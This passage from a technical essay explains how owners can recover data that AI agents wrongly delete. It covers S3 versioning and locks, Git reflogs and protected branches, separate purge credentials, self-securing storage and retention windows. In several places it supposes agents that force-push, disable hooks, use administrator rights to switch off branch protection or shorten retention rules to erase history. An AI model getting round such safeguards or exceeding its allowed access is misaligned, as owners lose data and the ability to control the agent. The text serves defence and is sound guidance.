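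S3 keeps a separate stack of versions for each object, with no single log for the whole bucket. Restoring one object is therefore easy, but reversing a bulk deletion takes more work. Suppose an agent deletes a directory of 10,000 files through S3 Files, which lets programs use a bucket as a file system. AWS explains that the service puts a delete marker on each object in the directory. The bucket has no single entry for the whole deletion like record 4 in the shop's log, so the owner has to find and remove all 10,000 markers while keeping those left by earlier, correct deletions.

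According to AWS, a request for a delete marker by its version ID returns an error message that includes the time S3 created the marker. A script can use these times to find the markers created while the agent was running. When a program requests a deleted object by name, the "not found" response indicates that a delete marker is the cause, so the program can tell a deleted object from one that never existed.

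AWS publishes a sample program, the Rollback Tool, that reverses changes made through S3 Files by handling delete markers and copying old versions so they become current again. It also reverses operations other than deletions, such as renaming a file, which creates a copy under the new name and a delete marker under the old one. The tool can reverse any combination of these operations because S3 Files never sends a delete request that specifies a version ID, which would permanently remove that version's contents.

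AWS's *Restoring previous versions* gives two ways to restore an overwritten object. The owner can copy an old version into the same bucket, where the copy becomes the current version and the other versions all remain. This corresponds to record 6 in the shop's log. The owner can also permanently delete the current version, which makes the one before it current again but destroys the newer contents. If an agent spoiled one page of a report and improved another, deleting its version also loses the improvement. AWS notes that S3's web console can't copy an old version into place, so a person using it would have to download the old version and upload it again, and may find it easier to delete the newer one.

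S3 stores each version as a whole object, so changing one word in a large file creates another full version. An owner can reverse the deletion of a current version but not of an older one. AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* explains that an ordinary delete request can also destroy data if the owner has suspended versioning. S3 gives objects added during the suspension the version ID "null". An ordinary delete request permanently removes the null version's contents and adds a delete marker, which also has the ID "null". A program that requests the object by name gets the same "not found" error as it would in a bucket with versioning on, but there may be no earlier version to restore.

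### Databases that can be queried as of a past time

An owner who suspects a bulk deletion may not know which items to look for, and a database that supports queries about its past contents makes them much easier to find. POSTGRES, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, built support for such queries into its storage. In project leader Michael Stonebraker's design, as *Looking Back at Postgres* (Hellerstein, 2019) recalls it, the database kept each record as a linked list of versions, each stamped with the ID of the transaction that wrote it. It also kept a list of committed transactions and their times, which it used to find the version current at any given time.

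*The Design of the POSTGRES Storage System* (1987) describes the stamps in more detail. Each version has a "min" value for the transaction that created it and a "max" value for the one that replaced it. The two values mark a period, as in Reed's scheme. A deletion fills in the last version's max value and adds no successor, so a query about record 4117 as of 14:59 on Friday returns 35, and a query as of 15:01 returns nothing.

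The shop could also query a period. It could ask for every customer record that existed at some point since Friday morning, with its min and max values, and pick out those that ended at 15:00 without a successor. That would find 4119 even if nobody had noticed it was missing. POSTGRES stored the first version of a record in full and later versions as differences from it, so reading a later version meant applying those differences.

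The same design simplified recovery from crashes. Stonebraker disliked relying on complicated recovery code that ran only in rare emergencies. In POSTGRES, an unfinished transaction had overwritten no old data, so the database could ignore the versions that transaction had written.

A background program called the vacuum cleaner moved old versions from magnetic disk to an archive, which could use write-once media. It first copied the data and built the archive's indexes, then updated the first versions in the live database, and only then reclaimed the space. A crash partway through could leave duplicates or wasted space, but the old versions still existed in at least one place. Users could mark a table "no-archive" if they did not want to keep its history.

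These features did not last. Kolovson (2024), in *I implemented the first "Vacuum Cleaner Daemon" in Postgres*, attributes this to performance problems and a belief that keeping past versions was impractical even with regular vacuuming. According to Hellerstein, the developers of PostgreSQL, the open-source successor, removed time travel and adopted a conventional log for crash recovery.

PostgreSQL still creates a new version of a row when a program updates it, but now does so to let transactions already in progress keep reading the old version during the write. Users can no longer query earlier states of the database. *Re: 'TID index'*, a message on the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list, describes today's vacuum command as a reduced form of the original cleaner. The command frees the space that old versions occupy without archiving them. After a wrong deletion, a customer's details may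 therefore remain in the database's files for some time, but an ordinary query can't return them, and the next vacuum may destroy them.

Hellerstein thought that cheap storage made the original idea ready to be revived. Neon keeps the historical page versions that such a feature needs, and stores them outside PostgreSQL's own files, where the vacuum command does not reach them.

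## Is keeping the data in git enough?

Many people who use agents already have a versioned store on their computer in Git, a program that records successive versions of the files in a folder. Most programmers keep their code in it, and it can reverse many wrong deletions. Zhong and colleagues' example of an easy recovery is a single Git command. But Git only protects what someone has committed, or saved as a version, and it normally keeps those versions in the same folder as the files, where an agent can delete them too. To rely on Git, an owner needs frequent automatic commits and a second copy where the agent can't change or delete existing versions.

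### How Git stores a commit

Git addresses the contents of a repository (a folder it manages) by hash, as Venti does. According to Git's documentation, the objects it stores never change once created. A blob object holds one file's contents but not its name. A tree object represents a directory and lists each file's name next to the ID of its blob. A commit object holds the IDs of the top-level tree and the previous commit (its parent), along with the author, the time and a message.

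Each commit therefore describes the whole folder, including unchanged files. This takes little space because those files keep their existing blobs. If a programmer changes 2 files in a repository of 1,000, the commit adds 2 new blobs and reuses the other 998.

A branch is a movable name for a commit. jvns.ca's *Git's Core Data Model* notes that Git keeps branches in the repository's .git/refs/heads directory. When someone makes a new commit, Git moves the branch to it and leaves the earlier commits unchanged. To find an old version, Git starts at the branch and follows the parent commits back.

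### Restoring a file that an agent deleted

Suppose the shop keeps its price list and returns policy as two text files in a repository. In this table, C1 to C4 stand for commit IDs, and P1 and R1 for blob IDs.

| Commit | Change | Parent | prices.txt | returns.txt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Owner adds the price list | None | P1 | – |
| C2 | Owner adds the returns policy | C1 | P1 | R1 |
| C3 | Agent deletes the returns policy | C2 | P1 | – |
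| C4 | Owner restores the returns policy | C3 | P1 | R1 |

After C3, the returns policy is missing from the folder, but C2 still lists it and its blob still exists. The owner runs "git log -- returns.txt", which lists the commits that changed the file, and sees that C3 removed it. The owner then runs "git restore --source=C2 returns.txt" to copy the file back into the folder, and commits it as C4. The restore command affects only that file, so any edit made to the price list after the deletion would remain.

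C4 contains the same names and contents as C2, so both commits use the same tree. The deletion and the restore together add two small commit objects to the repository and no new copies of any file.

Suppose that instead of committing a deletion, the agent decides the project was better at C1 and runs "git reset --hard C1". This moves the branch back to C1 and makes the folder match it, which removes the returns policy. An ordinary listing of the history no longer shows the commit that added the policy. It shows only C1, because each commit records its parent but not its children.

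C2 is still in the repository, and the owner can find it through the reference log, or reflog, in which Git records each move of a branch. Git keeps another reflog for HEAD, its name for whatever the user is currently working on. The command "git reflog" would show something like this, with the newest entry first:

| Entry | Branch now at | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C1 | reset: moving to C1 |
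| 1 | C2 | commit: Add returns policy |
| 2 | C1 | commit (initial): Add price list |

The owner runs "git branch recovered C2", which gives the lost commit a name again, and can then copy the file from it as before.

Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* works through a similar case, then a harder one in which the reflogs are deleted. Even then, "git fsck", which checks a repository for damage, can list objects that no other object or name points to, including a "dangling commit". The list gives only types and IDs, so in a busy repository the owner may have to open many abandoned commits to find the right one.

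### How long an abandoned commit survives

In git, an object is reachable if a branch, a tag or a reflog entry leads to it, directly or through other objects. Git's clean-up process, called garbage collection, never removes reachable objects, so a file that an agent deletes in an ordinary commit is safe as long as the branch keeps its history. After the hard reset, only the reflog leads to C2, and reflog entries expire.

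By default, Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days, or 30 days if the branch's current commit no longer leads back to them, according to its reflog manual. Once nothing leads to an object, garbage collection removes it if it is more than two weeks old, according to Git's list of settings. If C2 is already that old when its reflog entry expires, the first clean-up after day 30 can remove it.

Some contents never appear in a reflog, so Git keeps them for only the two weeks. When a user stages a file (marks it for the next commit), Git immediately stores its contents as a blob. If an agent then deletes the file and clears the staging list, "git fsck" can still find the blob, but not the file's name.

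These are minimum periods, because Git doesn't clean up on a fixed schedule. It checks from time to time and usually does nothing until the repository has around 7,000 loose objects (ones not yet packed together) or more than 50 packs. A commit that changes one file in the top-level folder creates three objects, so reaching the first limit would take about 2,300 such commits. A repository with few new commits could therefore keep an abandoned commit for years.

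How long abandoned commits last also depends on the version of Git. According to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026), Git's maintenance command now combines packs gradually by default and runs a full garbage collection only when it would merge the whole repository into one pack. Some abandoned commits will probably last longer as a result, but the change was meant to save time, and owners can't rely on it to keep commits for any set period.

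An owner can set these periods to "never", but anyone who can run commands in the repository can change them to "now". Git's own guide to shrinking a repository describes how to rewrite the history without a large file, delete the reflogs, run garbage collection and remove every unreachable object regardless of age. People follow similar steps to remove a password they committed by mistake. An agent asked to make a repository smaller could easily do the same, and on the owner's machine it usually has the purge permission.

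### What a local repository doesn't protect

Git can't restore work that nobody has committed or staged. If the owner had changed a price ten minutes before the agent's hard reset, the reset would have replaced the price list with the version in C1, and neither the objects nor the reflog would contain the new price. An unfinished merge of two branches carries the same risk. Agents put more work at risk because they can change dozens of files between commits.

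Owners also use a file called ".gitignore" to list files that Git should skip. Zhong and colleagues point out that these are often the sensitive files and the large ones. A folder of customer photos or a file of local settings may therefore stay in a repository for years without ever being committed. Git also doesn't protect files outside the repository, which agents damage too.

Git records whether a file is executable but not its other permissions, so a file that only its owner could read may be readable by other accounts after it is restored. If the folder contains a second repository, the outer repository normally stores only a commit ID for it, not its files.

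The most serious weakness is that Git keeps the history inside the project folder. Objects, branches and reflogs are all in an ordinary directory called .git, so an agent that deletes the whole folder deletes the history with it. Deleting only part of .git can also make work harder to recover. When a user sets unfinished work aside with "git stash", Git keeps a direct reference only to the latest item and finds the older ones through a reflog. If a clean-up script removes the logs, the owner can recover the older items only by searching through dangling commits.

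### A remote copy that only grows

Most teams also keep a copy of the repository on a server, which Git calls a remote, and send it new commits by "pushing" them. The remote survives the loss of the local .git directory, but it doesn't receive the local reflogs, so an owner can't use it to find commits that nobody pushed. According to Git's manual, the server also accepts requests to delete a branch unless its configuration or a hook (a program that Git runs at certain moments) forbids it.

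A push can also rewrite a branch. Programmers often tidy their history before sharing it by changing the last commit or combining several into one, and Git 2.54 adds an experimental command for rewording or splitting an older commit. These edits replace old commits with new ones, so an ordinary push fails if the server already has the old ones. Programmers usually get around the error with a force push, which points the server's branch to the new commits and abandons the old ones. An agent that gets the error may well force push too.

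A server can refuse such pushes. Git's "receive.denyNonFastForwards" setting rejects any update that is not a fast-forward, even a forced one. An update is a fast-forward if the branch's current commit is an ancestor of the new one, so everything reachable from the current commit is also reachable from the new one. Because this holds for each update, every version that ever reached the branch stays reachable, and garbage collection never removes it. The branch is therefore an append-only store. A push can still delete every file from the latest version, but the earlier versions remain in the branch's history.

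With this rule alone, an agent could still delete the branch and recreate it with a different history. *Introduce receive.denyDeletes* (Krüger, 2008) added a second Git setting to prevent this. The setting covers only branches, so an owner who marks important versions with tags needs a separate rule for those.

A repository's owner can set up both protections on GitHub's website. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a protection rule blocks force pushes and deletion by default, and that it can cover one branch, all branches or those whose names match a pattern. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a newer kind of rule that can also protect tags. People with free accounts can use these rules only in public repositories. For private ones, they need a paid plan or their own server.

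How well the rules protect a branch also depends on which credentials the agent has. By default, GitHub's branch protection doesn't apply to administrators. The owner can extend it to them, but an administrator can still edit or remove the rules. A person working alone is normally the administrator of their own repository, so an agent that uses that person's login can switch off the protection and rewrite the branch.

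### Automatic commits from a separate account

A protected remote keeps only what has been pushed to it, so the owner also needs a process that commits and pushes without waiting for a person or the agent. With Git 2.54, an owner can define a hook once in a personal configuration file and have it run in every repository, for example to push after each commit. But the hook does nothing until someone commits, and an agent that can edit the configuration can disable it with one line.

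A sturdier arrangement runs a small program under its own account. The program commits the agent's folder before the agent starts and after each command the agent runs, then pushes to the protected remote. Git can keep the history directory apart from the files it describes, so the program can store the history where the agent's account can't write. The program's account also holds the credential for the remote, where the agent can't read it. That credential permits ordinary pushes but no administration.

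Keeping this history separate from the agent's own repository also lets new versions keep reaching the server after the agent resets a branch. If both used the same repository and the agent reset the branch from C2 to C1, the next automatic commit would have C1 as its parent, and the server would reject it because the server's branch is at C2. The server would reject every later push until someone repaired the branch, so the old versions would be safe but no new ones would arrive. With a separate history, the reset is only a change to the files for the program to record. It records that returns.txt has disappeared, and the owner can restore the file as easily as if the agent had committed the deletion.

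The program can include ignored files, but this would send passwords to the server and leave them in a history that is hard to rewrite. A reasonable compromise is to include ignored data but leave out secrets, which the owner can often reissue. The program can also include the user's other folders, but Zhong and colleagues consider tracking every file an agent can reach resource-intensive. Git has to scan the whole folder for changes, then hash each changed file and store a copy, so the time and storage needed grow with the number and size of the files.

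Even with frequent commits, some versions never enter the history. For example, as with NaSh, a file that one command both creates and deletes is never saved. An edit the owner makes a few seconds before the agent overwrites it is also lost, unless the program also commits when files change.

### Large files and live databases

Git handles text much better than large binary files such as video. Copying a repository normally means downloading every version of every file, including deleted files. In an example from Git's maintenance guide, a user adds a 5-megabyte archive to a repository of about 2 kilobytes and removes it in the next commit, but the repository and every new copy still take up almost 5 megabytes. Git can store similar versions of a text file compactly, but a small edit to a compressed video can change most of the file's bytes. Twenty versions of a 1-gigabyte video could therefore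 take nearly 20 gigabytes on the server and on the computer of everyone who copies the repository.

S3 also stores each version in full, but users can download only the one they need, and the owner can permanently delete a single old version. Removing an old version from Git means rewriting the commit that introduced it and every later commit, which the protected remote rejects. A versioned object store is usually better for large files.

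A live database needs different treatment because the database software keeps changing its files while Git reads them one after another. A commit may therefore combine a file from before a transaction with another from after it, and the database may not start from that combination. The agent may also send a delete command to a database on another machine, in which case nothing in the agent's folder changes and the program has nothing to commit.

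The shop could export its customer records to a text file every night and commit the file. If the export has one line per customer, comparing Friday's file with Saturday's would quickly show that 4117, 4118 and 4119 had disappeared, and the owner could look up why. Like the nightly backups, though, the exports would miss the phone number the clerk entered for 4117 on Friday morning. Recovering it would require a history that the database itself keeps.

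## Who can still erase the history?

A history inside the database would let the shop recover the phone number that its nightly exports missed, but someone can nearly always remove that history. An append-only rule protects data only from people and programs that can't change the rule. A database administrator can drop old versions, just as the administrator of a GitHub repository can switch off branch protection.

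The table below shows whether common protections preserve old contents against four threats, listed from least to most powerful. A mistaken command is an ordinary request to delete current data. An agent with normal credentials can do anything the data's everyday users can do. An agent with administrator credentials can also change permissions and settings. Closing the account removes everything in it. "Yes" means the owner still has the old contents afterwards.

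| Protection | Mistaken command | Agent with normal credentials | Agent with administrator credentials | Account closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versioning, with the purge permission in the normal credentials | Yes | No | No | No |
| Versioning, with the purge permission held separately | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lock that an administrator can lift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lock that nobody can lift early | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
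| Copy under another provider, with its own credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Storage that prevents the deleter from destroying the contents does so only until the retention window ends. Without that protection, the deleter can destroy them, though it may never do so.

### Separate credentials for writing and purging

An agent that edits files in an S3 bucket needs permission to write new versions and perhaps to add delete markers, but it rarely needs permission to delete versions permanently. Withholding that permission lets the owner recover good versions even after the agent has saved bad ones over them. An agent that has it might permanently delete good versions when told to cut the storage bill.

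An agent that lacks permission to delete versions may still be able to erase the history through other permissions. If it can edit lifecycle rules, it can shorten the retention window to a day, and S3 will then purge the old versions automatically. If it can suspend versioning, it can stop S3 from keeping the history of any file the agent writes from then on. Microsoft warns that a compromised account with the right permissions can switch off soft deletion before deleting the backups. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre adds in its 2024 guidance, *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, that an attacker can make encrypted backups useless by deleting the key. The agent's account should have none of these permissions.

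BorgBackup, a backup program, can enforce the separation on the server that receives the backups. In its append-only mode, a compromised machine can send new backups but can't permanently delete old ones. But Borg still records the machine's delete requests, and they take effect when someone later opens the store without append-only mode, perhaps for a routine clean-up. Before doing that, the owner has to check for unwanted deletions. In *questions about append-only mode repository*, a thread on Borg's mailing list, one participant calls the mode a "misfeature" because using it correctly takes a lot of low-level knowledge of the program.

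Another protection is to delay every purge so that the owner has time to cancel it. This works only if the requester can't shorten the delay and somebody sees the request in time. NCSC advises pairing the delay with an alert that reaches the owner even if an attacker controls the owner's systems. It also suggests that a backup service could refuse destructive requests from all of the customer's accounts, including those used by administrators and by programs such as backup agents. The customer would have to authorise any exception through a separate channel agreed in advance. An automated system that controlled the customer's whole network would still need to compromise that channel.

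### Locks that an administrator can and can't lift

An administrator can usually grant any account, including their own, permission to purge, so separate credentials alone don't stop an agent with administrator rights. A retention lock can, because it attaches an end date to a version and the store rejects any request to purge that version before then.

According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the S3 lock requires versioning and applies to individual versions. Ordinary delete requests still succeed, so most programs keep working, but a request to permanently delete a locked version gets an "access denied" error.

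The lock has two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can lift the lock or delete the version if the request includes an instruction to bypass the lock. S3's web console includes that instruction by default, so an administrator with the permission may delete a locked version there without noticing the lock. In compliance mode, no user can delete the version or shorten the lock, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. Users with the right permission can extend the lock. S3 also offers a "legal hold", which has no end date, but anyone with permission to place a hold can also remove it.

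Compliance mode is the only one of these that stops an agent with administrator credentials. It also prevents the owner from undoing mistakes, so someone who types 10 years instead of 10 days has to keep the data for 10 years or close the AWS account. AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first.

A default lock on a whole S3 bucket protects recent work but leaves old files exposed, because S3 counts the lock period from the day it created each version. If the shop sets a 30-day lock and saves its price list in January, the lock will have expired by March. An agent with the purge permission can then destroy the list immediately, even if the shop still uses it.

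S3's "variable retention" solves this problem. While a setting called an event hold is on, S3 keeps moving the retention end date forward so that it is always, say, 30 days away. Releasing the hold fixes the date at 30 days from the release. In compliance mode, an agent that released every hold would still have to wait 30 days before it could purge anything, which gives the owner time to notice. AWS recommends the feature for owners who want time to recover from ransomware or accidental deletion.

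### Self-securing storage

On an ordinary computer, the operating system controls the disk, so an intruder who takes over the operating system can overwrite any block, including old versions kept by a versioning file system. In 2000, Strunk, Goodson and colleagues proposed in *Self-Securing Storage* that the storage device itself should keep the versions, whatever the computer asked it to do. They assumed that any request from the computer could come from an intruder.

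The S4 prototype (unrelated to Amazon's S3) is a versioned store that computers use over a network. Many versioning file systems save a version only when a program closes a file, so a compromised computer could prevent new versions by never reporting that it had closed the file. S4 therefore saves a version for every change. Users can read and restore earlier versions themselves.

The device removes old versions only after a guaranteed "detection window", such as a week or a month, which an administrator sets. Two commands can purge versions sooner, one for a single item and one for the whole device, and a third changes the length of the window. Strunk and colleagues put these commands behind separate administrative access, such as a well-protected cryptographic key or a physical switch on the device, which an agent with complete control of the computer can't flip. Ordinary users can't purge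 even their own files, though they can hide an old version from everyone except the device's administrator.

An intruder could still try to fill the device with junk. Strunk and colleagues rejected three simple responses. If the device discarded its oldest versions to make room, the intruder could destroy the history by writing enough data. If it stopped making versions, nobody could later separate the intruder's changes from legitimate ones. If it refused further changes, everyone's work would stop. They chose instead to slow down any machine that wrote suspiciously large amounts, so that a person could step in before the space ran out. They said that experience would show how well this worked. An agent stuck in a loop could also fill the device by accident.

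The protection made the prototype less than 13% slower than similar systems without it. It doesn't cover data that never reaches the device, such as a file created and deleted while still in memory.

Cloud storage provides part of this separation, because a customer's computer can send requests to the store but has no direct access to its disks. But if the credentials on that computer include the purge permission, an intruder can request a purge.

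### Expiry rules and garbage collectors

In stores that reclaim space, a program usually has permission to purge data, and it can go wrong like any other automated deleter. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for programming teams, ran a job that deleted old database snapshots. In May 2023, an update to the job replaced a call that deletes a database with one that deletes the server hosting it, according to Microsoft's explanation, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo*. The job then deleted a server in southern Brazil that held 17 databases, according to Techzine. The service there was down for more than ten hours, partly because customers can't restore a deleted server of this kind themselves, so the team had to wait for Microsoft's Azure engineers.

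The job needed permission to delete snapshots, but its credentials evidently also let it delete servers. With narrower permissions, the same typo would have produced an error message.

An expiry rule can also delete the wrong versions while working as designed. If a rule keeps the latest five versions of each file, an agent that saves a corrupted file five times in a minute leaves the last good version outside the five, and the next clean-up deletes it. Attackers can do this on purpose. *Is a safe `forget` command possible when the append-only client was compromised?*, a discussion on the forum of the backup program restic, describes an attacker who needs only the right to add backups. The attacker adds fake ones minutes before a monthly clean-up, so that the rule treats the real ones as outdated. The discussion quotes restic's documentation, which advises against ever running automatic expiry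 on an append-only backup if a machine that can write to it might be compromised.

NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed period instead of keeping a fixed number of them, which defeats this attack until the period ends. The documentation of rustic, another backup program, gives similar advice but warns that a rule that keeps everything from the past seven days won't protect the last good backup if the rule runs eight days after that backup was made. The period has to be longer than the owner is likely to take to notice the problem.

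S4's clean-up program follows such a rule. It frees only versions older than the detection window, and no ordinary request can make it start sooner. In S3, an owner can impose a similar limit on a clean-up script with a compliance-mode lock. S3 will then refuse to purge a version before its lock expires, even if the script has purge permission and a bug makes it send the request.

### When the provider deletes or closes the account

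AWS says the only way to delete data before its compliance-mode lock expires is to delete the AWS account that holds it. No setting inside an account can protect against the loss of that account, whether the customer closes it by mistake, an intruder closes it deliberately, or the provider closes it.

In May 2024, a deletion on this scale hit UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the cause to early 2023, when Google's staff used an internal tool to set up one of UniSuper's private clouds, a group of servers reserved for a single customer. They left one parameter blank, so the tool set a default term of one year, which nobody knew about. When the term ended, the system automatically deleted the private cloud. Google notifies customers before deletions they have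 requested, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so it received no warning.

In effect, an expiry rule deleted a whole environment of UniSuper's servers and databases. UniSuper could not have prevented this by restricting its own staff or agents, because Google's system carried out the deletion.

UniSuper had duplicated its systems, but Google's system deleted the private cloud that contained both copies. UniSuper (2024) said in a joint statement with Google that the copies were in "two geographies", whereas Google's later report describes two zones within one region. In either case, the distance between them made no difference. Recovery took several days of round-the-clock work.

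Backups made the recovery possible, but the two companies describe them differently. UniSuper credited backups held with another provider. Google credited backups in its own storage service, in the same region as the deleted systems, along with third-party backup software. Google also reported that the rest of UniSuper's account was unaffected, although news of the incident encouraged the idea that the entire account had been deleted. The case therefore shows that backups must be stored where a single deletion cannot remove both them and the original data. It is weaker evidence that they must be with a different provider, although deleting the whole account would probably have removed the backups in Google's storage too.

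A suspension can lock an owner out of an entire account without deleting anything. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), from the hosting company Railway, describes how an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's production account on 19 May 2026, along with many other customers' accounts. Railway regained access to the account within about ten minutes, but its last disks took roughly another hour and a half to come back, and the whole outage lasted about eight hours. Railway had spread its databases across several of Google's zones, but the suspension covered all of them. InfoQ (2026) noted that Google had not publicly explained the suspension, so this description of the cause comes only from Railway.

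A copy with another provider protects against both kinds of event if the owner sets it up properly. A synchronised replica would repeat a wrong deletion, so the second store has to keep old versions or ignore deletions in the first. The agent's account also shouldn't have a credential that can delete the copy. For example, the second account can fetch the data itself, which requires only read access to the first. NCSC adds that the owner must be able to reach the backups even if an attacker has disabled every company login, for instance through a separate account or with a passphrase on paper that the provider can check by phone.

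### How the Wellcome Collection protects its archive

The Wellcome Collection, a museum and library in London, combines several of these protections. It keeps two copies of its digital archive in S3 and another in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Wellcome's *Delete protection on the production storage service* explains its engineers' choices.

The Wellcome Collection's standard administrator and developer roles can do almost everything in S3, but its engineers explicitly denied them permission to delete or write objects in the archive's buckets. Other AWS accounts that need the archive can only list and read it. The engineers describe the restricted roles as "slightly less destructive", which is about right. The denial stops a developer's mistyped command or an agent using the developer's role, but anyone who can edit the role can remove it. An owner who copies this arrangement should also deny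 the separate permission to delete object versions, which the engineers don't mention.

Versioning on the buckets gives the engineers 30 days to reverse an accidental deletion. They don't use Object Lock, because they occasionally need to delete material, which the lock would prevent. They see Object Lock as a feature for data that an organisation must keep for a set period, for example to comply with the law.

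For the most serious cases, the team that runs the archive relies on the Azure copy, which none of its members can write to. To get access, they have to ask another team, D&T, and approval and set-up typically take several days. They would then have to remove a temporary legal hold before they could delete anything. An agent with the archive team's strongest credentials might destroy both copies in S3, but it would need help from people outside the team to reach the Azure copy.

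A compliance-mode lock would also stop someone with D&T's credentials from deleting material. The Wellcome Collection gave up that protection so that it could still remove material itself. This seems sensible for an archive with its needs, because losing all three copies would take mistakes or compromised accounts in two separate teams.

### Tamper evidence and preservation

Some append-only systems can show that someone has altered the history but can't prevent it. They usually rely on a hash chain, in which each record's hash depends on the record's contents and on the hash before it. With rᵢ for record i and H for the hash function:

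hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Changing record 2 changes h₂, which changes h₃ and every later hash. Anyone who noted the latest hash before the change can recompute the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to collections of documents that AI agents consult. Each entry in a document's history has a hash that covers its content, author, time and position. A second log records the state of the whole collection at intervals and links to the individual histories. An auditor can then check which version of a policy an agent read and whether anyone has changed that version since. The paper leaves the prevention of tampering to future work.

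If someone removes record 2, the change to customer 4117's phone number, from the shop's log, the owner can tell from the broken chain that the log is no longer intact but can't read the phone number from a hash. The owner can recover the record only if a copy survives somewhere else, such as on an old laptop. The owner can then hash the copy, and a match with h₂ confirms that it is genuine.

A hash chain can also fail to reveal tampering if the latest hash is stored only with the log. Removing the newest records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, and someone able to rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash. Git has the same limitation. Each commit's ID depends on its parent's, so a colleague who recorded the branch's latest commit ID before a force push can tell that its history was replaced, but the ID won't restore the lost files.

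A retention lock preserves a file's contents but does not show whether they are correct. If an agent saves a corrupted file, the lock protects that version just as well as the good one before it, and the owner still has to work out which to restore. Strunk and colleagues' device helps by keeping a log of every request, including the user and machine behind it, alongside the old versions. Only the device can write to the log.

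## How long must old versions be kept, and what does that cost?

Locks and separate credentials protect an old version only until its retention window ends. An owner can therefore reverse a wrong deletion only if

detection delay + time to start the restore < retention window

The second term is the time between noticing the loss and securing the old version, which includes finding someone with access and working out which items are missing. A hold that blocks purges, like the one S3 offers, can shorten this to minutes. Without a hold, some versions may expire during a long restore.

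The retention window also has to start when a version stops being current. S3's default locks count from a version's creation, so files older than the window are unprotected. *Deciding when to forget in the Elephant file system* (Santry, Feeley and colleagues, 1999) describes a versioned file system that counts from the change that replaced or deleted the version. With a seven-day window, the owner of a year-old file then has a week to recover it after an agent deletes it.

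### The chance of noticing in time

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the total delay on the left of the condition is exponentially distributed with a mean of 7 days. The chance that a window of W days is long enough is then

P = 1 − e^(−W/7)

A 48-hour window catches about 25% of cases and a 30-day window about 99%.

Two sets of deletions with the same average delay before anyone notices can need different retention windows. Suppose 90% of deletions have a mean delay of 2 days and the other 10% have a mean of 52. The overall mean is still 7 days, but a 30-day window misses 5.6% of cases instead of 1.4%. Real delays are probably mixed in this way. Staff notice an emptied database within minutes, but nobody may open last year's tax records until the next return is due. At Google Music, the first complaint came 29 days after the faulty pipeline first ran.

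### Google's 60 days and three layers of defence

Google reports that people notice or report most hijacked accounts and data integrity problems within 60 days, and concludes that the case for longer soft deletion may not be strong. Hijackers commonly delete the owner's data before using the account for spam. Many problems could still surface later, though, and Google's own hardest recoveries involved slow corruption or deletion discovered weeks to months after the release of the bug that caused it. Shorter periods suit services with a lot of short-lived data, where keeping deleted items is expensive. Privacy law may also limit the period.

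Google combines soft deletion with backups and early detection. Restoring from an old backup can be slow. If the last full backup is three years old and every backup since has been a daily increment, a restore has to apply more than 1,000 backups in sequence, and any of them might fail.

To detect problems early, Google runs programs called validators that look for inconsistencies in the data. One checks that the files in Google Drive match the listings in users' folders. In 2013 it automatically repaired a fault that would otherwise have been an emergency. Gmail's validators take no more than 24 hours to find bugs that make stored data inconsistent.

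Faster detection improves the odds of recovery without using more storage. In the illustration, only the ratio of the window to the mean delay matters, so cutting the mean delay from 7 days to 1 would raise the share of incidents caught within a 48-hour window from 25% to 86%. Faster detection also makes the restore easier, because fewer later changes depend on the damaged data.

Validators use a significant portion of Gmail's computing resources, though, and slow the service for users. The largest is too big to run in a day, so Google splits it into 10 to 14 parts and runs one part daily, which means a fault can go undetected for up to two weeks. Google says most small teams can't afford to build such a system themselves and recommends a shared one. A consistency check can also miss a deletion if an agent removes both a file and its folder listing, because the remaining files and listings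 still match. A daily list of everything the agents deleted would be cheaper and could reveal such a loss, provided the owner reads it.

### How much space a window takes

If the amount of live data stays about the same, the total storage is

S = L + V × W

where L is the live data, V is the volume replaced or deleted each day and W is the window in days. For 1 TB of live data with 2% daily change, V is 0.02 TB, so a 30-day window needs 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.6 TB. With ten times the change, it needs 7 TB.

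The table below combines these figures with the invented delays from the first illustration.

| Window | Share of deletions caught | Storage at 2% daily change | Storage at 20% daily change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 25% | 1.04 TB | 1.4 TB |
| 7 days | 63% | 1.14 TB | 2.4 TB |
| 14 days | 86% | 1.28 TB | 3.8 TB |
| 30 days | 99% | 1.6 TB | 7 TB |
| 60 days | 99.98% | 2.2 TB | 13 TB |

Extending the window from 2 days to 30 adds about half a terabyte of storage if 2% of the data changes daily, which is a small amount for the protection it gives. At 20% daily change, the extension adds 5.6 TB, and the money might achieve more if spent on faster detection.

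V depends on how the store records a change. S3 keeps a whole object for each edit, while a store that shares unchanged blocks keeps only the blocks that differ. *Chronos* (2026) presents a system that gives agents separate working copies of data. The system includes a file system that divides files into 4-kibibyte blocks. In a test, changing one block in a 128-mebibyte file added one block. OverlayFS, a Linux file system in the same test, copied the whole file, 32,768 times as much data.

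Sharing blocks saves less space when a program rewrites a whole file with different contents, and it saves none for a deleted file unless another file uses the same blocks. Planning from an average rate of change can also underestimate the space needed. If an agent rewrites every record in the 1 TB store once, the store needs another full terabyte until the retention window ends.

### Early measurements on file servers

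Santry and colleagues measured daily changes on a server at HP Labs, where about a dozen researchers kept 15 GB of files. Over five working days in 1999, programs wrote an average of 112 MB a day. Of this, 98.7% went to temporary files and files that programs could regenerate, and only 1.4 MB a day went to files whose old versions seemed worth keeping. The split is approximate because Santry and colleagues sorted the files by rough rules, such as the ending of each file's name.

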